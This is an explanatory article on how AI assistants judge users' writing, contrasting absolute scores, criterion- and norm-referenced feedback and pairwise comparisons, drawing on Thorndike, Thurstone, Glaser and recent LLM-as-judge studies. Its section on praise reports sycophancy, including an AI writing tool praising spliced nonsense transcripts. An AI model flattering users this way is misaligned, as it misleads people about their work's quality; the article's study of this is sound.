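# Comparative, pairwise and percentile judgments of users' work by AI assistants

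## What does it mean to judge work by comparison instead of by a score?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on a great deal of text. The assistants can read a document and write about it, and many people use them to find out whether their writing, research or code is any good. An assistant can grade the work on a scale or check it against requirements. It can also compare the work with an earlier draft, a few well-known pieces, or everything of that kind that people write. Psychologists and teachers have argued over grading and comparing for more than a century, and since 2023 researchers have taken up the same argument with language models as the judges.

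Take a user who pastes the first chapter of a first novel into an assistant and asks whether it is good. The question leaves the form of the answer open, and users seldom close it. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) found that students who wanted an essay evaluated made little effort to specify how, beyond including the writing prompt, though a couple asked outright for a grade. So the assistant chooses the form, and it might reply in any of these ways:

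- "8 out of 10."
- "It meets these requirements and misses this one."
- "It is stronger than most first novels."
- "The second draft is better than the first." (For this the user must have pasted both.)

An absolute score, which researchers also call a pointwise score, is a grade that a judge gives to one piece on its own. If an AI assistant gives a user's chapter 8 out of 10, it is hard to say what would make that score wrong, because the assistant has usually not decided what a 7 or a 9 would look like. If a second assistant gives the same chapter a 6, the two may disagree about the chapter, or they may agree about it completely and use the scale differently. The score doesn't help the user revise, and whether an 8 is high enough to send the chapter to a literary agent depends on what the other chapters in the agent's inbox would have scored.

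The reply about requirements is criterion-referenced feedback, which tells the user whether a piece meets stated requirements, regardless of what others have done. Suppose the chapter must keep to one point of view, make clear where and when the story happens, and give the protagonist something to want, and the assistant says the last is missing. Anyone can check this by reading the chapter. The protagonist might announce on page four that she means to get her brother out of prison, which would prove the assistant wrong. If the assistant is right, the user knows what to write next. The weakness of this feedback is that somebody chose the requirements, and a dull chapter can meet them all.

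"Stronger than most first novels" is norm-referenced feedback, which tells the user where a piece stands among other pieces. The body of work with which the assistant compares the piece is the reference population. A percentile is the share of that population that the piece is better than, so "most" claims a percentile above 50. New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* gives a school example, in which a pupil at the 90th percentile has outperformed 90% of the group that set the norm. One could test the claim about the novel by drawing a hundred first novels at random, removing the names, and asking readers to compare each opening chapter with the user's. If the user's chapter beats only thirty, the claim is probably wrong. The tester would first have to decide whether "first novels" means published ones, submitted ones or all drafts, including abandoned ones, and that choice could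 change the result considerably. The reply also judges the user's whole book, though the assistant has read only one chapter. A user who trusts the reply learns something about whether to send the book out, but not what to change.

When an assistant says the second of a user's two drafts is better, it makes a pairwise judgment, a decision about which of two pieces is better. The judgment is false if good readers who see both drafts unlabelled mostly prefer the first. The user can act on it immediately by keeping the second draft, though both may be unpublishable. The assistant can also compare the user's work with a reference piece, a particular work of known standing. Futurism described an author who wanted ChatGPT to score the first page of her upcoming novel from one to ten. She first "calibrated" the chatbot by having it critique *The Fault in Our Stars*, which she counted among the best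 books of all time. One bestseller is a poor basis for calibration, but she had recognized that a score needs a point of comparison.

### Paired comparison before computers

In *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing* (1911), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described how to build a scale for school compositions using only judgments of better and worse. Of 110 competent readers, 83 preferred a pupil's description of sunlight on water to another pupil's account of a schoolroom, and 82 preferred the schoolroom account to a portrait of a man who "has two eyes and his nose is red". Because almost the same share of readers agreed on each pair, Thorndike treated the two differences in merit as about equal. With enough specimens, one could find a series that rose in equal steps, like the marks on a ruler.

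Thorndike's collaborator M. B. Hillegas built the scale. Two years later, in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*, Thorndike applied the method to passages by famous writers. His unit was a difference in merit that 75 of 100 judges get right, and his zero was a specimen with roughly no merit. He used the judgments of 160 English teachers to place a passage by Thackeray at 6.5, level with two high-school paragraphs, and one by Washington Irving at 8.22. Seventy percent of the teachers judged a college freshman's paragraph better than the Thackeray passage.

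Thorndike knew this looked odd, and he explained it with a footrace. If two sprinters ran one at a time, spectators without watches would often misjudge which was faster, so a scale built from their judgments would put the fastest runner in the world not far above an ordinary schoolboy. Distance on such a scale measures how reliably judges can see a difference, not how much the difference is worth, so more careful judges would stretch the whole scale.

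Thorndike made a modest case for comparison. A teacher who grades alone makes two kinds of error: her private scale is off, and she misjudges where the composition falls on it. A shared set of reference pieces removes the first error, but she can still misjudge how the composition compares with them. Thorndike expected half of all grades to remain off by a full unit or more.

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, supplied the theory in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same reader, shown the same two handwriting specimens on different days, will not always pick the same one. So each piece has a most common impression, its scale value S, and a spread of impressions around that value, which Thurstone called its discriminal dispersion, σ. The law connects these to the choices that judges make:

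S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's fluctuations on the two pieces, and x₁₂ is the proportion of judgments favouring piece 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. In the simplest case, the spreads are equal and the fluctuations are uncorrelated, so the distance is 1.414 times x₁₂, in units of σ. If 75% of judgments favour the second draft of the novelist's chapter, x₁₂ is about 0.67 and the drafts are about 0.95 units apart. At 50% the distance is zero. The formula needs some disagreement to measure a distance. At 100% it gives no finite answer, because unanimous judgments show the order of the drafts but not how far apart they are.

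Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method allows formal checks of consistency. For instance, the distance from A to C should be close to the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Thurstone's law leaves the zero point arbitrary, and Thorndike had to set his using an outside opinion about which specimen had no merit. Paired comparisons could therefore rank ten thousand first chapters without showing whether the best of them deserved a publisher.

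### Norms and criteria

The other distinction, between standing among others and meeting a requirement, comes from the psychologist Robert Glaser. The testing specialist W. James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* that Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War. The forces had limited openings and wanted the best applicants, so it made sense to compare each score with those of earlier trainees. Glaser later worked on programmed instruction, which taught material in small steps. Its designers revised the lessons until nearly every pupil learned the material. Nearly all the pupils then scored close to the top, so ranking their scores was pointless.

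Glaser named the two ways of reading a score in 1963. Fulcher and Svalberg (2013), in *Limited aspects of reality*, quote him as saying that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard". They trace the idea to a slightly earlier chapter by Glaser and David Klaus, which uses the example of a machinist. One can list what an apprentice, a journeyman and a master must each be able to do, and then check which of those things a given machinist does, without comparing them with other machinists.

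Popham insists that the labels describe the interpretation, not the test. A pupil who spells 90% of the words on a test correctly has mastered 90% of the list. The same pupil may be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells. Likewise, one reading of the novel's chapter can support both the list of requirements and the comparison with other first novels. A writer who fixes every fault on the list has met the criteria, but will still fall in percentile if other writers improve faster.

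Over the next decade, many educators came to use "criterion" to mean a pass mark. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, attributes part of the confusion to Glaser, who had mixed the idea of an absolute standard with that of a described behaviour. For a novelist, a description such as "The protagonist wants nothing yet" is more useful than "below the standard" because it identifies something to work on.

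Gene Glass, an expert on educational measurement, thought pass marks indefensible. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) describes a reading test on which second-graders had to mark the word that the examiner read aloud. Two items tested the same narrow skill of recognising "ir", but 88% of the children got "girl" right and only 56% got "firm" right. A rule such as "eight out of ten correct" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which items are on the test. Glass concluded that education should replace "good" and "bad" with "better" and "worse", and that change is the safest thing to look for. This is a strong argument for telling the novelist only that the second draft is better than the first.

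The philosopher Michael Scriven had objected to Glass that arbitrary standards do less harm than none. Glass disagreed, but he granted that the problem of setting a standard returns when someone has to decide how much improvement is enough. The novelist faces this problem when her second draft is better and she still has to decide whether to send it out or start a third. Glass also seems to go too far. His examples count against numbers with no fixed meaning, but not against a plain observation about what a chapter contains, which a reader can verify without comparing the chapter to anything.

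### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to evaluate a text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name and described three formats. In the first, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In the second, it grades a single answer. The third adds a reference solution to either format. Unlike a reference piece, a reference solution shows the judge what a correct answer looks like. They expected single grades to miss subtle differences and to shift more when the judge model changes. Pairwise judgments are hard to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pieces, so a hundred chapters make 4,950 pairs.

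Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, put Thurstone's question to language models, asking them either to score a text from 1 to 10 or to choose between two. They checked only whether the models ranked the texts correctly because, they argued, scores often have only relative meaning. Both formats are still in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for each. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain in *JudgmentBench* that people who build evaluations rarely explain why they chose one or the other. Comparison ordered texts more accurately than scoring did, both in Liusie and colleagues' tests of moderate-sized open models and in Yang and colleagues' tests of lawyers and language models on legal work. But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, warn that setting two texts side by side can magnify unimportant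 differences of tone or style. In their tests, such differences swayed pairwise judgments more often than scores.

Almost all of this research concerns machine-written text, and the verdicts go to engineers. When a novelist asks an AI assistant to judge a draft, the verdict goes directly to the person who wrote it.

### When nearly everything gets praise

Assistants tend to be sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. For Apolitical's *Disarming the sycophant*, a contributor spliced random fragments of meeting transcripts into nonsense and asked an AI writing tool how good the writing was. The tool praised the text's engagement, clarity and tone, and suggested minor improvements.

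Praise of this kind can sound sincere, and even be correct in a given case, but still carry almost no information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all first chapters are strong, and that an assistant praises 95% of the strong ones and 90% of the weak ones. Its praise should then raise the novelist's estimate of the chance that her chapter is strong from 50% to only 51%. If the assistant praised only 20% of the weak chapters, the same praise should raise her estimate to 83%. The value of the praise therefore depends on how often the assistant gives it to weaker work, which a user who has pasted in one chapter cannot know.

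A judge's ordering is which pieces it ranks above others, and its placement is where its scores sit on the scale and how widely they spread. A judge that gives three chapters 8.2, 8.5 and 8.9 may have them in the right order while placing all of them near the top. Someone who sees all three scores can recover the order, but the writer of the weakest chapter sees only her 8.2 and takes it as a good result.

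Comparisons could give her some of the information the score hides, because a judge comparing chapters can't favour one without marking down another. If it compares ten chapters in every possible pair and may not declare ties, its 45 judgments produce 45 wins and 45 losses. If it scores them instead, it can give all ten an 8. Comparison helps only if the chapters really differ. Glaser's pupils bunched at the top because they had all learned the material, so a teacher would have found out little by ranking them.

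Comparison limits how many works a judge can favor only if the judge actually makes the comparisons. An assistant that has read only one chapter can tell everyone who asks that their work is "stronger than most first novels" as easily as it can give them "8 out of 10". The comparative claim is still easier to disprove. If every first novelist received it, it would be false for about half of them, and anyone who collected the replies could show this without reading the novels.

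## Why is an AI's absolute score hard to interpret?

If an AI assistant gives a novelist's chapter 8 out of 10, she can misread the score in three ways. The assistant may score everything too high or too low, so that its 8 matches a literary agent's 6. It may use only a narrow range, giving weak chapters 7.5 and brilliant ones 8.5, so she can hardly tell from an 8 which kind she has written. Its scale may also be inconsistent, so that 8 out of 10 doesn't match 80 out of 100 from the same model, or 8 out of 10 from next month's version.

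These faults need different corrections. Someone who knows that an assistant scores two points too high can subtract two. Scores packed into too narrow a range have to be spread out instead, and neither correction keeps working if the unit changes. An assistant can have all three faults and still put every chapter in the right order, so a test that checks only the ordering will miss them.

### Thirty-three judges and one pass mark

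Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared LLM judges with people experienced in the work being judged. Their test, O*NET-BENCH, draws on 45,796 ratings from an earlier survey, in which American workers rated AI-written responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that the response needed complete rework, a 7 that it was just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 that it was superior. Lyu and Thompson counted 7 or more as acceptable.

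They then compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 of the ratings. A configuration is a language model and a way of using it, such as showing it examples first or having it rate several responses at once. To test whether the configurations ranked responses as the workers did, they took pairs of responses to the same task that workers had rated differently. A configuration got one point for agreeing with the workers' preference, half a point for a tie and nothing for the opposite preference. Guessing would average 0.5. All 33 configurations beat that, and 25 reached at least 0.60.

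The judges agreed far less about how many responses were good enough. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates for the same responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

| Rater | Ordering (0.5 is chance) | Average difference from workers, in points | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
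| Qwen, fine-tuned, several responses together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and a version of Qwen trained further on the workers' ratings ranked the responses equally well, but Opus accepted 3% of them and Qwen about 90%. Workers found most responses acceptable in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings, while Opus did so in only one. Llama gave almost every response an 8. Even a model with a nearly correct average can accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.12 points off on average, but its scores bunched near the pass mark, so it accepted far too many.

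Of the 33 configurations, 29 gave lower scores than the workers did, and the median gap was 1.18 points. AI scores are therefore not always inflated, although language models do tend to overrate conference papers, and an assistant may flatter a user who asks about her own work. The prompts in this audit described the responses as a colleague's, so the models were not judging the user's own work. A novelist who subtracts two points from every AI score to allow for flattery may be adjusting it in the wrong direction.

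Simple models based on surface features ordered the responses about as well as the judges did. The word-frequency model in the table uses only which words a response contains and how often, and it came within 0.015 of the best judge. It had an advantage over most of the judges, because Lyu and Thompson fitted it to 36,649 worker ratings. But a still simpler model, which used only a response's length and its position in the set, scored 0.592, about the same as Opus. Agreement with human preferences at this level doesn't show that a judge has understood the work.

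Only one worker rated each response, so the worker may have been wrong in any single disagreement. Random rating errors would lower the ordering scores, but they would roughly cancel out in an average, so they can't explain a gap of three points. The workers as a group could still have been too lenient. Even if they were, one judge accepted 3% of the responses and another accepted 98% of the same ones, so at least one of the two was wrong.

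### Why the right order doesn't give the right level

In Lyu and Thompson's example, a worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They agree on which summary is better in all ten pairs, so the judge would get a perfect result on any test of ordering. But with a pass mark of 7, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

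A short proof shows that this can happen with any set of scores. Let x stand for a judge's score for a piece, let x̄ be the average of its scores, and choose any other average m. Then replace every score using

x′ = a·x + b, where a > 0 and b = m − a·x̄

Since a is positive, the higher of two scores stays higher, so every pairwise judgment stays the same. The new average is a·x̄ + b, which equals m. The same ordering is therefore compatible with any average, and changing a can make the spread as wide or as narrow as one likes. In the example, a = 1 and b = 4 turn the judge's scores into the worker's.

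A bounded scale limits how far apart two raters' average scores can be when they rank the same pieces identically, without ties. Five different whole numbers from 1 to 9 must average between 3 and 7, so two raters who rank five summaries identically can differ by at most 4 points on average, as the worker and the judge in the example do. The gap can be larger with fewer pieces. A judge could give a novelist's two drafts 1 and 2, or 8 and 9, and prefer the second draft in both cases.

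This problem applies to comparisons too. Like Thurstone's scale, a ranking alone cannot show whether a piece is good enough, and comparing more of the novelist's own drafts would not help. Researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the quality of each piece from its wins and losses in pairwise judgments. The model's predictions depend only on the differences between these estimates, so adding ten to every estimate leaves the predictions unchanged, and the model does not include a pass mark.

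Judging pieces together can make scores less informative about absolute quality. Lyu and Thompson had the fine-tuned Qwen rate responses one at a time, then rate all the responses to a task together after seeing a rated example. Its ordering improved from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its average score for a task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096, and the correlation for whole occupations fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Its scores now mainly reflected where a response ranked within its set. The same result appeared with a second set of tasks and workers, but four models without the extra training showed no clear fall, so the effect may be specific to this model. If it does carry over to assistants, a 9 for the best of five drafts might show little more than that it was the best of the five.

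To learn how good her drafts are, the novelist needs to compare them with something other than each other. That could be a stated requirement or a piece that has already been accepted, such as the opening chapter of a novel that an agent took on.

### Marks that crowd toward the middle

The workers in O*NET-BENCH rated AI-written text, but universities have tested language models on students' own essays, where a few marks can change the class of a degree. The largest of these tests, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, was led from Cambridge and used 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had submitted for formal assessment. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the essays from 0 to 100. The team tried 27 prompts and kept the best for each model, then combined the three models' marks. The combined mark fell in the same degree band as the human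 one for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

In the study announced in ai@cam's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the spread of every model's marks was narrower than that of human markers, at between 0.47 and 0.82 of the human spread. On average, the models marked essays that humans had given 75 several points lower, and essays that humans had given 50 several points higher. Some prompts gave the expected distribution of marks and told the model to correct for this tendency, but it persisted even with the best of them. The researchers warned of grading that "underestimates brilliance".

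When the team had 100 essays marked again over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time and Claude 98%. A student who asks twice and gets 64 both times learns that the model is consistent, but not whether the essay deserves 64.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a more severe narrowing of marks in 50 first-year bioscience essays. Two versions of ChatGPT marked each essay on seven criteria under four conditions, some of which included examples of human marks. Their average marks looked reasonable, ranging from 3.6 below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 above it, but their marks for individual essays were much less accurate. The models' predicted mark was roughly 66 for an essay that humans gave 50 and roughly 67 for one that humans gave 80, so a 30-mark difference almost vanished.

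GPT-5.1 Instant produced both ends of that range of averages, using the same marking criteria. It averaged 3.6 marks below the humans in one condition and 7.3 above them when it marked the essays one after another in a single chat. Kay and colleagues couldn't explain the rise. Students who paste several essays into one conversation could also get higher marks without knowing why.

Regression to the mean is probably part of the reason AI scores in such studies sit closer to the middle than human marks. An essay that a marker gives 80 is usually good, but the marker may also have been generous that day, so a second human marker would give it a lower mark on average. For the same reason, weak essays would get higher marks the second time. This affects any study that sorts essays by the same human marks it compares with the AI's.

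*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for it. Twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English-language school essays. On the Brazilian essays, which were marked from 0 to 1,000, the models averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. Two trained people had marked each of the English essays, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by one person's marks and compare the models' marks with the other's. The models' marks were still squeezed toward the middle in two of the four sets of essays, but not in a third. In the fourth, a set of long narratives, the pattern reversed. The university figures are therefore probably too large. Narratives are also the closest of these essays to a novelist's chapter, so a good novelist can't assume that an assistant underrates her.

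Squeezing scores into a narrower range doesn't always raise the marks of weak writers, because a judge may also be harsh on all the essays. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Gemini marked the weakest group of essays 0.59 levels below the human label and the strongest group 1.09 levels below, so the gap between the groups narrowed even though both lost marks.

In an experiment at Durham University, showing AI models marked examples changed both the level and the spread of their marks. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, gave five models 55 scripts, each made up of five short physics essays. Human marks averaged 66.3 with a standard deviation of 6.1. Without examples, the models' marks averaged 52.4 with a standard deviation of 11.0, so they were harsher and more spread out. The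 researchers then added five marked scripts for reference, from poor to excellent. The models' average rose to 64.0 and their standard deviation fell to 4.3, below the human figure. The average error of their combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed.

However, the correlation between the models' ordering and the humans' was 0.03, or practically nothing. The models' marks fell where marks usually fall, but they didn't show which scripts were better. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who awards those marks in reverse order still gets the average and the spread exactly right. Getting the level right therefore doesn't guarantee the right order, or vice versa. The Durham result isn't strong evidence against the models, though, because the human markers' own orderings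 correlated at only 0.05, so there may have been no agreed order to find. On exam questions with definite answers, the same models ordered responses much as the human markers did.

### Points without a fixed size

A user can adjust for one assistant's scoring habits only if its points keep the same value. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model, texts and criteria the same and changed only the range of possible scores. They converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 to compare them. On a range from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to 80. The model seems to have chosen a familiar round number without adjusting for the top of the range.

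Scores shifted with ordinary changes of range as well as with unusual ranges such as 6.2–7.2. Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the average for one set of chatbot answers from 97.4 to 93.3 out of 100. Scores for open-ended work shifted more than scores for work with a right answer. On average, changing the range moved 20.7% of writing scores by more than ten points out of 100, compared with 7.3% for one set of mathematics problems. The shifts were smaller when the researchers told the judge to give the maximum to any excellent response, and stronger models' scores generally shifted less.

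Scores differ even more between models. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient and the harshest of Sunkavalli's twelve judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000, although all twelve correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). On the English essays, the gap between the judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. An update can also move the scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had. A student who resubmitted an unchanged essay after the update would seem to have got worse.

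Human marks can correct some of this. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh model, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays. After Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate the model's average error and removed it, the model wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Lyu and Thompson also corrected their judges' averages almost perfectly, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Even for this partial correction, a novelist would need dozens of chapters of known quality, all scored by the same version of the assistant with the same prompt, and she usually has only one chapter, whose quality she doesn't yet know.

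## Are pairwise judgments by language models more stable than scores?

A novelist with two drafts of a chapter can avoid the trouble with scales by asking an AI assistant which is better. The answer needs no pass mark or fixed unit, but it can still be unstable in four ways. The assistant might choose the other draft when she asks again. A different assistant might disagree with the first. Both assistants might disagree with her readers. Both might also be wrong in a case where she knows the right answer, for example because she deliberately spoiled one draft.

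A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. The evidence that comparing works better than scoring is strongest for agreement between different judges and more mixed for agreement with people.

### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often a model changes its mind. The test used 29 tasks, from writing and coding to ethics, each with two AI-written answers of similar quality. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from a judge's most common verdict:

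flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

A judge that picks the second draft in 43 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 14%, close to the average of 13.6%. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on roughly three tasks in ten, and had a flip rate above 20% on another 28% of tasks. The highest flip rate was 56%, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some flips may come from position bias.

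The scores were also unstable, with 44.7% of their variance coming from a judge giving the same answer different scores. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The difference between two single scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. By a rough calculation, scoring each answer once would rank the two answers in the same order as the judge's average scores only 60% to 65% of the time, whereas a single comparison matched the judge's majority verdict 86.6% of the time. For these close pairs, scores were probably even less stable than comparisons.

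Yagubyan draws a less favourable conclusion: the average scores barely differ, so the judges may be naming winners where quality doesn't really differ. That is possible, but the experiment included no human judgments of the same pairs, so it can't rule out that comparing reveals small, real differences that whole-number scores hide.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found evidence of such hidden differences. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give, but the user normally sees only one score. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on pairs of answers in which the better one was already labelled. In 17% of the pairs, the most probable score was the same for both answers. In 72% of these ties, the better answer had the higher average when all possible scores were weighted by probability.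 An assistant that gives both of the novelist's drafts an 8 may therefore still favour one of them.

Averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy over all the pairs from 84.0% to 88.0%, compared with 90.5% when it chose between the answers directly. Using unrounded scores therefore removed more than half of the advantage of comparing. Some smaller models did better with scores. On a second set of pairs, one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, reached 81.6% by scoring and at most 75.4% by choosing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model must be fairly capable to make use of two texts at once.

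Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes verdicts more stable, but it can take many runs. In Yagubyan's data, the vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and even 50 runs weren't enough on the 15 least stable tasks. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' output lowered the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

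Verdicts tend to be least stable when the two items are close in quality, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that these pairs often matter least for recovering a ranking. If a judge ranking a hundred chapters swaps the 41st and 42nd, the ranking barely changes. But the novelist is comparing only two drafts of the same chapter, which are likely to be close. If the assistant changes its verdict when she asks again, she at least learns that it judges the drafts to be similar in quality, which she couldn't have learned from a single confident answer.

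### Asking a different judge

Asking an assistant the same question ten times won't remove a consistent preference, such as one for short sentences. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much such differences in preference between judges matter. The study used about 350,000 judgments, mostly of 42 AI systems, each a language model with a particular set of instructions. Nine judge models scored the systems' answers to test questions three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

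Anand treats each score as an overall average plus a series of departures from it. Some systems are better than others, some questions are harder, and some judges are harsher. Harshness alone doesn't affect a ranking. What does affect it is any departure that favours one system over another:

- A system may do unusually well on one question.
- A judge may like a system more than other judges do.
- A judge may like one system's answer to one question, or may give a different score when asked again.

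These add up to the error in a system's average score:

σ²(error) = σ²(system × question)/q + σ²(system × judge)/j + σ²(system × question × judge)/(q·j) + σ²(run)/(q·j·r)

Here q, j and r are the numbers of questions, judges and runs. More questions shrink every term except the second, which depends only on the number of judges. With one judge and an unlimited supply of questions, the second term is all that remains. Reliability is the share of the variance in the final averages that reflects differences between the systems rather than error, so for a single judge it can never exceed

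ceiling = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

If the system variance is 3 and the system-by-judge variance is 2, one judge's reliability cannot exceed 3/5, or 0.6, no matter how many answers it reads. Averaging two judges halves the system-by-judge variance to 1 and raises the limit to 3/4, or 0.75.

The real ceilings depended on the judges and their instructions. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for testing chatbots, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges. Three of these were there only to test the method, including a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With just the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798. In a separate test with eight judges, Anand replaced the general 0–5 instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a 1–10 scale and supply reference solutions for some kinds of question. This raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798, the same figure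 by coincidence. Researchers often look for a reliability of at least 0.8. On three other sets of questions, the six current judges had ceilings between 0.829 and 0.929.

Anand then had four judges compare systems instead of scoring them. The judges compared each of 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o-mini's, and saw every pair twice in each order. The ceiling was 0.986, which means the judges almost entirely agreed about which systems did better.

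In this part of the study, only 11 systems and 19 questions had complete data in both orders, and the uncertainty interval ran from 0.934 to 1. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, so some differences were easy to see. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which answer came first, and one of the intervals reached down to 0.824. Anand points out that even this is above the scoring ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798. But the current judges reached 0.829 to 0.929 on the other question sets, so comparing probably improves less on scoring when the judges are good and the questions are well chosen.

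Comparison also introduced a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Anand could average the results from both orders, but a user who pastes in her old draft and then her new one has tried only one order. She could ask again with the drafts swapped.

Even with both orders, judges can still disagree fairly often about a single pair, because the near-perfect ceiling for systems assumes unlimited questions. Working back from Anand's figures, one judge comparing systems on a single question would have a reliability of about 0.42. The same calculation for scores, using the nine-judge MT-Bench figures, gives about 0.06. Some of this loss isn't judge error, because a weaker system sometimes does write the better answer. On Yagubyan's close pairs, where verdicts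 weren't averaged across questions, the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of 29 tasks.

### Recovering a known order

Judges who agree with each other can all be making the same mistake. On a set of news summaries, Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles. The reliability of the scores rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but their rank correlation with a panel of three experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

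One way to look for shared mistakes is to make texts whose order of quality is known in advance. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels, by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Then 51 lawyers compared the answers in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored each answer with a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points.

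The lawyers' pooled comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For their pooled rubric scores, the correlation was 0.150. The lawyers were also faster at comparing, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per pair and 4.73 minutes per score, although a pair contains twice as much text.

Single judgments were much less accurate than pooled ones. The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons and gave it the higher score in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. Pooling many weak judgments can still produce a nearly perfect order if their errors aren't all in the same direction. Yang and colleagues also tested eight LLM judges, five of which are in the table, and all eight did better when comparing answers than when scoring them.

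| Judge | Comparisons that favour the higher level | Pairs in which rubric scores favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.250 against 0.421 for its comparisons. Answers lost points under the rubrics for faults such as irrelevant material, and GPT-5.4 deducted more from the better answers. When Yang and colleagues removed the deductions, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%, so much of the failure came from how the points were counted. The lawyers' rubric scores hardly improved without the deductions, so their poor result needs another explanation. On about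 three-quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels earned the same points, so most criteria did not help to rank them.

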